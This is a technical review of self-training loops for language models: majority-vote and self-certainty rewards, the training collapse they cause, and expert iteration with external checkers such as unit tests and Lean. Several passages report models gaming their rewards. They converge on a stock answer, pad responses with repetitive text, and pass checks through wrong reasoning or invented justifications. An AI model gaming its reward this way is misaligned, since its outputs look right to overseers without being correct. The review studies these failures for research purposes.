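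Shafayat and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three sets of problems. They compared each run with one that used the known answers, and tested both on competition problems outside the training sets. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each training set. With two of the sets, it matched the best result from training with known answers. With the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it matched the known-answer run at first and reached about 75% of that run's final accuracy. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while the known-answer run kept improving slowly.

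At 16 problems per step, the model had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 problems when its accuracy peaked, which is less than one full pass through the set. Training repeatedly on the same problems therefore can't explain the fall. As accuracy dropped, the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped, and the model came to consistently give the stock final answer described earlier. This is training collapse, although papers on these loops often call it "model collapse".

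The pattern also appears with rewards other than majority voting. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs and probabilities. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training went wrong |
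|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

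The probability reward favours short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. He et al. suggest that averaging over tokens would reduce this bias. Their trajectory-level reward already averages over tokens, but it failed in a different way, because a model can raise the average by adding repetitive, predictable text.

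They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The number of training problems made a bigger difference. With majority voting, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward exploitation. All the runs had the same number of updates, so the larger sets didn't receive more training. Across three random seeds, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did. He and colleagues tested nothing between 128 and 512, so the threshold is approximate.

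The starting model also matters. With 1,024 training problems, Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting improved only the mathematics-specialised model, on both mathematics and science. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, made temporary gains in science but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting they tried.

### How agreement reinforces itself

Consider a single problem, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty weights each rewarded response by $e^{1/\beta}$, so a fully optimised round changes the odds of the majority answer to

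$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 each round. An answer that starts with 40% of the probability has 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the right answer starts in second place with 30%, the right answer falls to 18%, 8% and 3% over the same rounds, and soon the model almost never produces it.

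With the original model as a fixed reference, the majority answer's probability would stop rising at 64%. In practice, the penalty for moving away from the reference is often too weak to have much effect. Shafayat and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.001, which makes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ equal to $e^{1000}$, so a fully optimised round would put nearly all of the policy's probability on one answer.

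Real training takes many steps to get there because one update moves the policy only part of the way to the optimum. He et al. proved that training still converges to a policy that always gives the original majority answer, provided that the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely. In their theorem, the probability of all other answers is multiplied by about $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, but this rate assumes that every round is fully optimised, and partial updates can only be slower.

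To observe sharpening, researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model by majority vote on the same problems it has to solve. In the original work on TTRL, the majority answer was right on 66.4% of the problems in a mathematics test before training and on 85.2% afterwards. If learning from one problem didn't affect the model's answers to others, training could at most make the model give its most common answer to each problem every time. It couldn't make more of those answers correct. Some of what the model learns from one problem must therefore help it with others.

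He et al. saw this transfer in a small experiment. They trained a model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong. Two problems went from wrong to right when the model trained on other problems. But the same two had also become right when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct.

### Why wrong votes can still give the right update

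In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) start their explanation from the fact that all problems share one set of weights. Each update adds up the contributions of a whole batch. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own problem. Wrong labels matter only if many of them push the weights in a similar direction.

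Random errors show how an update can survive many mistakes. Let a response's correct reward be $r$, either 0 or 1, and suppose that it flips independently with probability $e$. Its expected value becomes

$$(1-e)\,r+e\,(1-r)=e+(1-2e)\,r.$$

When the training method subtracts the group's average reward, the constant $e$ cancels, leaving the correct update multiplied by $1-2e$. If 20% of rewards flip, the expected update is 60% as long but points the same way. Independent flips therefore slow learning without changing its direction, as long as the error rate is below one half.

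Majority-vote errors aren't independent within a problem, since every response with the winning wrong answer earns a reward. But they can still be unrelated from one problem to the next. To measure this, let $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between the correct updates for two different problems, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and let $\rho_e$ be the same quantity for the errors. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems in a batch have wrong labels, and that each error is about as large as a correct update. The part of the total update that points in a wrong direction then has length $R$, relative to the correct update, where

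$$R^2=\varepsilon\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Wilson and colleagues measured a $\rho_g$ of about 0.02 for one model. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the formula gives these values of $R$:

| Problems per update | Errors unrelated ($\rho_e=0$) | Errors as aligned as the correct updates ($\rho_e=0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
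| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors and aligned errors do similar damage when the batch is small. A larger batch removes the unrelated errors, but aligned errors grow as fast as the useful signal, so they leave a minimum error that no batch size can reduce.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors of majority voting were about as unrelated as random rewards. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the expected update from known answers, within the margin of error.

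Wilson and colleagues then showed that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. They took correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped about 20% of them at random. The resulting update pointed in nearly the same direction as the correct one, with a cosine similarity of about 1 (0 would mean the directions were unrelated). When they instead flipped the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the similarity fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by this rule, it fell to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. A judge with a consistent bias toward length or style makes systematic errors like these.

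The comparison covers only problems for which the model produced both right and wrong answers (164 of 256 for one model), because rewarding answers by comparing them with known answers gives no update otherwise. This leaves out problems where all the sampled answers are wrong but differ from one another. Majority voting still rewards one of those wrong answers, and there is no correct update to compare with. A hard training set contains many such problems.

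Similar updates also didn't produce equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with rewards based on either majority voting or known answers, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Single-answer accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with majority voting and 26 with known answers. The accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority voting, compared with 84.5% with known answers. Majority voting corrected some wrong majorities, including 13 of 66 among the hardest problems, but most of its benefit came from making single answers agree with a majority that had changed little.

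### Why more problems can cause collapse

Wilson and colleagues explain why the errors are harmless at first, but not why a model would end up giving the same answer to every problem. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes a mechanism for this based on the same shared weights, using a mathematical model simple enough to solve.

Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of answering plus on problem $i$ are

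$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem and $v$ affects all of them. In a language model, $v$ could represent a general preference for a particular number or format. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly problems share this preference. At the start, half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, all with the same log-odds $a$ in favour of the preferred answer.

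If each vote uses three samples and $p$ is the probability of plus, the average update to a problem is proportional to

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is zero for an evenly split problem, where the vote could go either way. It grows as the preferred answer becomes more likely, peaks when that answer has 79% of the probability, and then shrinks because there is little probability left to move.

Suppose chance gives every problem the same slight bias toward plus. Problems that lean toward plus become a little more decided, and those that lean toward minus become a little less decided. Below 79%, more decided problems produce larger updates, so the problems that lean toward plus now push harder on the shared preference $v$, and the bias grows. Above 79%, more decided problems produce smaller updates, so the bias fades.

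Whether the bias takes over depends on how long the problems stay undecided. Each one receives only $1/N$ of the training, while the shared preference receives all of it. Let $w$ be the size of the common tilt and $\eta$ the learning rate. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(a),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$\frac{d\ln w}{da}=\lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

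Let $F^*$ be the maximum of $F$. By the time the problems reach it, $\ln w$ has grown by $\lambda^2N\ln[F^*/F(a)]$. If the tilt starts at size $\delta$, it becomes large enough to flip answers when it has grown by a factor of about $1/\delta$. The critical number of problems is therefore

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

When $\lambda=0.2$, $\delta=0.01$ and $a=0.5$ (a 62% probability for each problem's preferred answer), $F(a)=0.058$, $F^*=0.096$ and $N_c$ is about 224. With 100 problems, the tilt grows only eightfold, from 0.01 to 0.08, before the answers are settled. With 500, the formula gives growth of about 29,000 times, far more than needed to tip every problem the same way.

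The result falls between the 128 problems that were stable for He and colleagues and the 512 that weren't, but only because of the values chosen for $\lambda$ and $\delta$. Doubling $\lambda$ would reduce the threshold to 56. In Ding's simulations, the numerator $\ln(1/\delta)$ behaved like a constant of about 2.6 instead of the 4.6 used here, which would put the threshold at 126. The simulations do support the form of the law. Collapse set in abruptly as problems were added, batch size had little effect, and models that started above 79% confidence never collapsed.

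### Where a real network departed from the theory

Ding next trained a small Transformer to tell whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. The training briefly used correct answers, then majority-vote rewards alone.

The test supported the idea that collapse needs a shared direction. Ding built a version of the network in which swapping the two halves of the input always flipped the sign of the output. No weight change could then push every problem toward the same answer, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned and became more common as the bias grew stronger. In the ordinary network, collapse was more likely with more training problems or a less confident starting model.

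The numerical predictions did much worse. Ding measured how strongly problems influenced one another before training, then used those values to simulate each run. The simulations ranked the settings well by risk, but they correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not in only 71% of cases. Always predicting collapse would have done at least as well. Nearly all the errors underestimated how often the real network collapsed. For one confident starting model, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

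One cause is that training changes how problems influence one another. At first, becoming more certain about one problem can make a network more certain about its existing answers to others, which protects it. This protection quickly weakened in some networks but changed little in the ordinary ones, so their unexpected collapses remain unexplained.

Ding also tried rewarding the network for using plus and minus equally often across each batch. In the simple model, a strong enough bonus prevents collapse and preserves accuracy. In the real network, it kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned another shared pattern that split the problems evenly but had nothing to do with the sums. A check only for a single dominant answer would have missed this failure.

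### One process, seen at different stages

These findings fit together if the errors of majority voting change character during training. Early on, a wrong vote on one problem may favour 12 and a wrong vote on another may favour 7/3, and the two updates have little in common. General improvements, such as finishing a calculation or stating the answer clearly, do add up across problems. Some of the early gain doesn't even need correct votes. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and accuracy on competition problems still rose. (Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, which makes such gains harder to interpret.)

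Once the model begins to favour one answer or pattern across many problems, its wrong votes share that bias, and averaging over a batch no longer removes them. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when this happens.

Slow accumulation of unrelated errors seems unlikely to be the whole cause. Over nine steps in Wilson and colleagues' run, the combined error grew roughly as $T^{0.59}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, while the combined correct signal grew as $T^{0.76}$. If those rates continued, the error would shrink relative to the signal. So either the errors later align or the correct signal runs out. The measurements stop at step 20, shortly after the policy's entropy began to rise sharply, and no experiment described here tracks the alignment of errors into a collapse.

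Small training sets are safer because the loop runs out of problems to learn from. Once all the samples for a problem agree, that problem no longer changes the model. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on the 30 problems of a single competition. Its samples came to agree on nearly every problem, but the answers still differed from one problem to the next, and accuracy stayed high. With thousands of problems, there are always some whose samples disagree, and these keep changing the model.

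This also reconciles Wilson and colleagues' advice to use fresh, varied problems with He and colleagues' finding that small sets are safer. Variety within each batch helps unrelated errors cancel. But when there are more problems in total, many of them stay undecided for longer, which in Ding's model gives a shared bias time to grow. A developer could therefore draw large batches from a small set of problems, though the model would then have less to learn from.

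### Stopping early or changing the labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough to choose when to stop. But early stopping requires some correct answers, and it only keeps the best model the loop has reached, without improving it further.

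Another option is to take the votes from a model that isn't changing. Shafayat and colleagues generated all their labels in advance with the original model. Because these labels don't change with the policy, always answering "0" earns almost no reward. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced updates that captured much less of the correct update. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but reduce learning, though Shafayat and colleagues' result suggests that the final loss in accuracy can be small.

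*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a compromise in which a "teacher" supplies the votes. The teacher's weights are a running average of the policy's, so it follows the policy slowly and almost stops changing by the end of training. In another version, a larger model rewords every problem, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. An answer that depends on superficial features of one wording then receives less reward.

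They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,100 problems from DAPO and obtained these accuracies:

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 9.2% |
| Vote on a rephrased question | 73.8% | 75.9% | 10.6% |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 14.3% |
| Teacher's vote on a rephrased question | 79.2% | 90.5% | 15.1% |
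| Known answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 20.6% |

GSM8K contains grade-school problems, which are much easier than those in MATH-500. The model's starting score of 26% on GSM8K probably means that it often failed to present its answers in the expected form, so the large gains on that test are weak evidence of better reasoning. On the two harder tests, the teacher produced about half of the gain that known answers did, and plain majority voting produced less than a third.

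Rephrasing kept training stable on an easier set of 7,500 problems, but not on DAPO. That makes sense if collapse comes from a shared preference, because a model that gives every question the same answer will also give it to the rephrased question. Training with the slow teacher remained stable on both sets. When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 fell from 80.6% to 78.0%, so the updates helped a little. But they also make the labels eventually follow the policy, so stability over a few hundred steps doesn't rule out a later collapse.

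Other methods reward more than the final answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards solutions whose intermediate steps already point to their final answer, because correct solutions tend to settle on their answer earlier. It also adds a bonus for less predictable steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 51.8% it scored when trained with known answers. Rewarding the steps makes it harder for a model to earn reward by repeating a stock answer, but the reward still comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, so He and colleagues place the method in the same class as majority voting.

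### Starting from more decided problems

Ding's theory suggests training on problems that the model is already fairly sure about. Shafayat and colleagues had tested this before the theory appeared. They kept the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the model's true accuracy or by how often its majority answer occurred, which requires no known answers. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both reached about the same accuracy as training with known answers on the full set. Confidence can therefore matter more than the number of problems, since a third of DAPO is still about 5,800 problems, more than ten times the number that led to collapse for He and colleagues, although they used a different model.

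A better starting model can help for the same reason. Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems. The model then improved under majority voting, and it improved more if they had first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems didn't work, even after the extra mathematical text.

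In the same study, Rahman and colleagues tested how well models cope with wrong labels by replacing a share of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still learned mathematics and science with 70% of the labels replaced, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%. This is consistent with the limit of one half for random flips, because a wrong label changes the reward only for responses with the right answer or the substituted one. All other wrong answers still earn 0, as they should.

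### Paying for rare answers

An exploration bonus rewards the model for giving uncommon answers, which directly opposes the pressure to agree. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large it has to be. Suppose the model answers a problem $G$ times and an answer that occurs $m$ times earns a bonus of $c\log(G/m)$. Near collapse, a typical informative group has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one different answer. The leading answer earns 1 for agreement and a small bonus, while the other earns only a bonus. The rare answer scores higher if

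$$c\log G>1+c\log\frac{G}{G-1},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c>\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}.$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.33 in such a group, and this triples the reward for agreement. The division also scales up any bonus added before it, so a bonus added afterwards needs a coefficient about two to three times as large.

Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong for half of them. Without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer for 66–79% of the eligible problems by step 200. Applying the bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division reduced that share to less than 2%, but applying it after the division with the same coefficient left the share at 62–77%.

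Preventing collapse preserved correct answers but made the model less likely to choose them:

| | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| pass@32 | 56.1% | 71.0% |

Before training, pass@1 was 35.4%, so the bonus removed nearly all of the improvement in single answers. Hwang and Hwang proved that, for a single problem in isolation, a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change their order. It can keep the right answer available but can't make it more likely than a wrong majority answer. Raising the sampling temperature does even less, since it changes the speed of collapse but not the outcome.

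The extra variety is useful only if something else can pick out the right answer. Hwang and Hwang used a separate reward model to choose among 32 responses to each problem. It chose correctly for 56.9% of the problems when the responses came from the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% when they came from the model trained without it, and 60.3% when they came from the original model, which had never trained on its own votes.

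## Does an external checker make repeated training safe?

Expert iteration replaces the model's votes with a verifier, so a popular wrong answer no longer earns a reward. The verifier doesn't guarantee that the loop keeps improving, or even that it stays stable.

### From search to filtering

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. It pairs a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slow search program, the expert. In each round, the expert searches for strong moves in positions from the apprentice's games, and a new apprentice is trained to imitate those moves. The new apprentice then guides the next search, which improves the expert too. The apprentice's gain in one round is limited by how much better the expert plays, and in this design the search keeps restoring the expert's advantage.

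Language-model versions usually replace the search with sampling and a fixed check. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for each question and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. For questions it got wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and added that reasoning to the training data without the hint. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model and repeated the process. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. The same model reached 60.0% when they trained it to answer without reasoning.

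In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled up a simpler version without hints, called ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models. Each round samples 32 solutions to every mathematics problem or 64 to every programming problem, keeps up to ten correct ones per problem, and fine-tunes the original model on them.

### What a perfect filter can achieve

Imagine that a loop of this kind has unlimited samples and that fine-tuning reproduces the kept data exactly. Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ passes the check and 0 if it fails. The next policy is then

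$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y'\mid x)\,c(x,y')},$$

which is the old policy conditioned on passing. The KL-penalised optimum given earlier approaches the same policy as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

Since $c^2=c$, filtering a second time changes nothing. If the model can solve a problem at all, the ideal loop converges after one round to a policy that always passes and keeps the old proportions among passing answers. If the model never solves a problem, the filter removes all its answers, so the model learns nothing directly from that problem.

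Later rounds can therefore help only by correcting an imperfect first round or by producing correct solutions to problems that had none before. Suppose the model solves a problem 2% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 32 samples is $1-0.98^{32}\approx48\%$, so about half of such problems contribute nothing to the first round. If training on the others raises the success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 81% in the second round.

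In STaR's arithmetic runs, this happened in stages. Without hints, the model generally couldn't add $n$-digit numbers well until it was good at adding $(n-1)$-digit numbers. Zelikman and colleagues note that improvement ends when the model stops solving new training problems. With hints, the model could learn several lengths at once, and its accuracy on sums of one to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.

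Most of the gains from ReST-EM came in the first round. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. One round with three times as many solutions per problem scored 40.3%. This suggests that repeating the loop does more than collect extra samples, but the difference is small. Singh and colleagues couldn't afford repeated runs to measure the variance, and in another test 4,000 training questions gave slightly worse results than 2,000.

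On APPS, a set of programming problems, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH. They also found that resets and continual training did about equally well on APPS, but the model trained with resets did much better on a separate programming test.

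### When wrong answers pass

Few practical checks are exact. A program can pass its tests and still contain a bug, and a solution can reach the right number through two errors that cancel. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and always pass, while 5% of its wrong answers also always pass. The filter keeps 10% plus $0.05\times90\%=4.5\%$ of all answers, and

$$\frac{4.5}{10+4.5}\approx31\%$$

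of the kept data is wrong.

Under ideal filtering, the share of wrong answers then stays at 31%, because every answer the new policy gives passes the check and another round has nothing to remove. If the checker made random errors instead of always passing the same wrong answers, repeating the check could clean up the data. For example, if each wrong answer had a fresh 5% chance of passing every time the check ran, the second round would cut the share from 31% to about 2%.

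The share of wrong answers grows if training favours them for some other reason. They may be shorter or more uniform, and so easier to learn. If each later round multiplied the ratio of wrong to correct answers by 1.5, wrong answers would make up half the output after two more rounds. The model may also start using a faulty method on problems it previously couldn't solve, where the method passes the same faulty check.

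Multiple-choice questions make such errors common. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, 20% of the guesses are right, so 23% of the kept reasoning comes from guesses. With two options, the figure is 43%. Zelikman and colleagues saw this problem in their trained models, which sometimes just asserted that the chosen answer had the property mentioned in the question. They consider filtering out bad reasoning in tasks with few options an open problem.

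At higher sampling temperatures, STaR's model more often reached a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. On arithmetic, its written reasoning eventually became meaningless and it stopped improving. Hints that reveal the answer carry a similar risk, because the model can generate a made-up justification for it. Singh and colleagues left hints out because, in early tests, hints produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. A check on the final answer can't detect this faulty reasoning, which shows up only on problems where it gives a wrong answer.

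### Why the gains run out

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a filter can still improve a model's responses. It defines the generation-verification gap as the average score of the responses after filtering minus the average score before. If fine-tuning reproduces the filtered responses with little error, the next round can raise the average score by about this gap.

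With an exact checker, the gap on a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ is $1-p$, so it closes only when the model always solves the problem. When a model checks its own work, the gap can close much earlier, because the model may no longer be able to tell its remaining errors from correct answers.

Song and colleagues found this when models with 7 to 72 billion parameters repeatedly filtered their own answers to grade-school math problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more in the first round than the gap could explain, because fine-tuning had taught them to put answers in the required format. Some of the large first-round gains in other studies may have the same cause.

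An outside check can add a lot in Sudoku. Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved 4-by-4 puzzles in 0.6–2.1% of attempts, and filtering the answers by their own judgement added essentially nothing. The 72-billion-parameter model succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, and filtering its own answers added 17 points. A short program can check a finished grid perfectly, so with that check even the smallest model would have had some correct solutions to learn from.

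An imperfect outside checker may also become less useful over time. When Song and colleagues kept the checking model fixed and had stronger models write the answers, the generation-verification gap shrank, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A loop that improves its answering model but never its checker could have the same problem.

Even with reference answers, a model may get worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They sampled 50 answers per problem, used the reference answers to sort right from wrong, then trained with SFT, DPO or the two in alternation. Single-answer accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. For example, Llama 2's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from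 41.6% to a peak of 53.9%.

While accuracy rose, the models' solutions became less varied and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined. Wu and colleagues call this "self-improvement reversal". Finite sampling is one likely cause, since ideal filtering would preserve the mix of correct solutions. If a correct method accounts for 10% of the model's right answers to a problem, ten kept solutions will miss it 35% of the time. The same loss of rare items drives model collapse, and an exact check doesn't prevent it because it tests only whether each solution is correct.

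The evidence on pass@k is mixed. In Song and colleagues' self-checking loop, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, possibly because the models rejected rare correct answers. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@k at every $k$ they tested, usually most at $k=1$. ReST-EM used reference answers, limited how many solutions each problem could contribute, and reset the model every round. Wu and colleagues also used reference answers but trained continually, so resets may help preserve variety. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. In 2025, Zhipeng Chen and colleagues found that using a verifiable reward for single-answer accuracy made models choose more conservatively and explore less.

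### A rise and fall in code training

The most dramatic failure with an external checker is in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026). Lin used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, to train Qwen2.5 models to write Python programs. The reward was 1 if a program passed every unit test and 0 otherwise. In one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The problems all came from the same collection, so a change of task can't explain the fall.

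Lin then split training into ten "campaigns" of 20 steps, each starting from a model produced by the previous one, and compared three remedies. The first, a between-campaign memory called CARE, selects the best saved model after each campaign and shortens or rejects the next campaign if performance fell badly. The second, early stopping, also passes on the best saved model but limits the next campaign to about three steps beyond the point where the last one peaked. The third replaces REINFORCE with GRPO. The table shows average pass@1 at the end of the tenth campaign.

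| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with memory | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with memory | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0% |

With only three to five runs per setting, many of these differences are uncertain. But memory did beat plain REINFORCE on the smaller model, by 0.4 to 8.9 points (95% interval). On the larger model, early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the final score, but combining them didn't help on average. Two of the three combined runs beat their GRPO counterparts by about three points. The third reached 64.8% in its seventh campaign but fell to zero by the end of the tenth.

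A penalty on KL divergence didn't prevent the falls either. In a separate test with three 50-step campaigns, models with a fixed penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, while models without it ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin argues that the penalty tied each new campaign to an already damaged model.

Performance fell with almost no warning. In the ten-campaign REINFORCE runs on the larger model, 78% of the drop from peak to end typically came in a single step. Performance fell below 30% of its peak at step 16.7 on average, leaving no usable steps in which to react. Lin suggests that falling entropy or less varied programs might give earlier warning, but didn't test a predictor based on them.

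Some of this suddenness may come from the measurement. Each step's score is the share of 16 programs that pass on one randomly chosen problem, so an easy problem followed by a hard one looks like a collapse. Even if every problem were equally hard and the model's true pass rate stayed at 25%, the best of 20 scores would be about 20 points above the last one on average. Lin reports an average drop of about 17 points for the larger model. Lin averages over five steps when analysing trends, which reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

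Other results suggest that the final scores exaggerate the damage. In the 50-step test without a KL penalty, the second campaign started at 63%, although Lin says it began from the model that had just scored 6%. One model that scored 0.9% in Python at the end of its ten campaigns still solved 22.3% of C++ problems. When Lin retested 7-billion-parameter models after five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, they averaged 41.5% on held-out Python problems, compared with 34.2% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model. However, another comparison in the same paper gives only 12.3% for five campaigns of plain training.

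The long run is harder to dismiss as noise because its decline to near zero was sustained, but it is a single run. A trial with Google's Gemma 3 rose from 0% to 32.8% and returned to 0%, but it adds little evidence because it lasted only 20 steps.

### Is the algorithm at fault, or the loop?

In Lin's long run, the reward itself collapsed, which rules out reward exploitation and points to a fault in the optimisation. A method that reliably increased the reward would not lose almost all of it on the same kind of problem.

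Plain REINFORCE could contribute to this because Lin's version doesn't subtract the group's average reward. When all 16 programs pass, it still makes those programs more likely, at the expense of correct programs it happened not to sample. The expected update is zero, but each update is random, and repeated random updates can narrow a policy much as repeated sampling narrows the Gaussian loop. GRPO doesn't have this problem. It also learns from failures, whereas programs that score 0 have no effect on the update in this form of REINFORCE.

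GRPO raised the final scores of the larger model, but the average drop within a campaign hardly changed, from 17.6 to 16.5 points. Either GRPO fixes only part of the problem or much of that drop is measurement noise, which would affect both methods equally. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Evidence from other loops suggests that collapse isn't inevitable. Training with known answers stayed stable in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. ReST-EM also avoided collapse, but it ran for only a few rounds, reset the model each time and used held-out problems to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

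The plateau more likely comes from the loop itself. A better algorithm can fit the passing answers more closely, lose fewer rare methods and avoid sudden drops in performance, but it still learns nothing directly from problems the model never solves. Getting past the plateau requires a stronger search, hints or new problems of suitable difficulty.

### Training against a proof checker

Formal mathematics comes closest to having an exact check. A program such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its language, so a lucky guess or a persuasive but flawed argument fails. Stanislas Polu and colleagues applied expert iteration to Lean proofs in 2022. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this system also relied on many samples per problem, a separate model to guide the search, and a starting model already trained on a lot of mathematics.

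AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combined the same kind of check with tree search and a far larger supply of problems. Another model translated math problems written in ordinary language into millions of formal statements, which AlphaProof learned from by trying to prove or disprove them. For especially hard problems, it also generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original. This addresses the main limit of filtering, because AlphaProof can solve and learn from an easier variation when it can't yet solve the original. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, though some took days.

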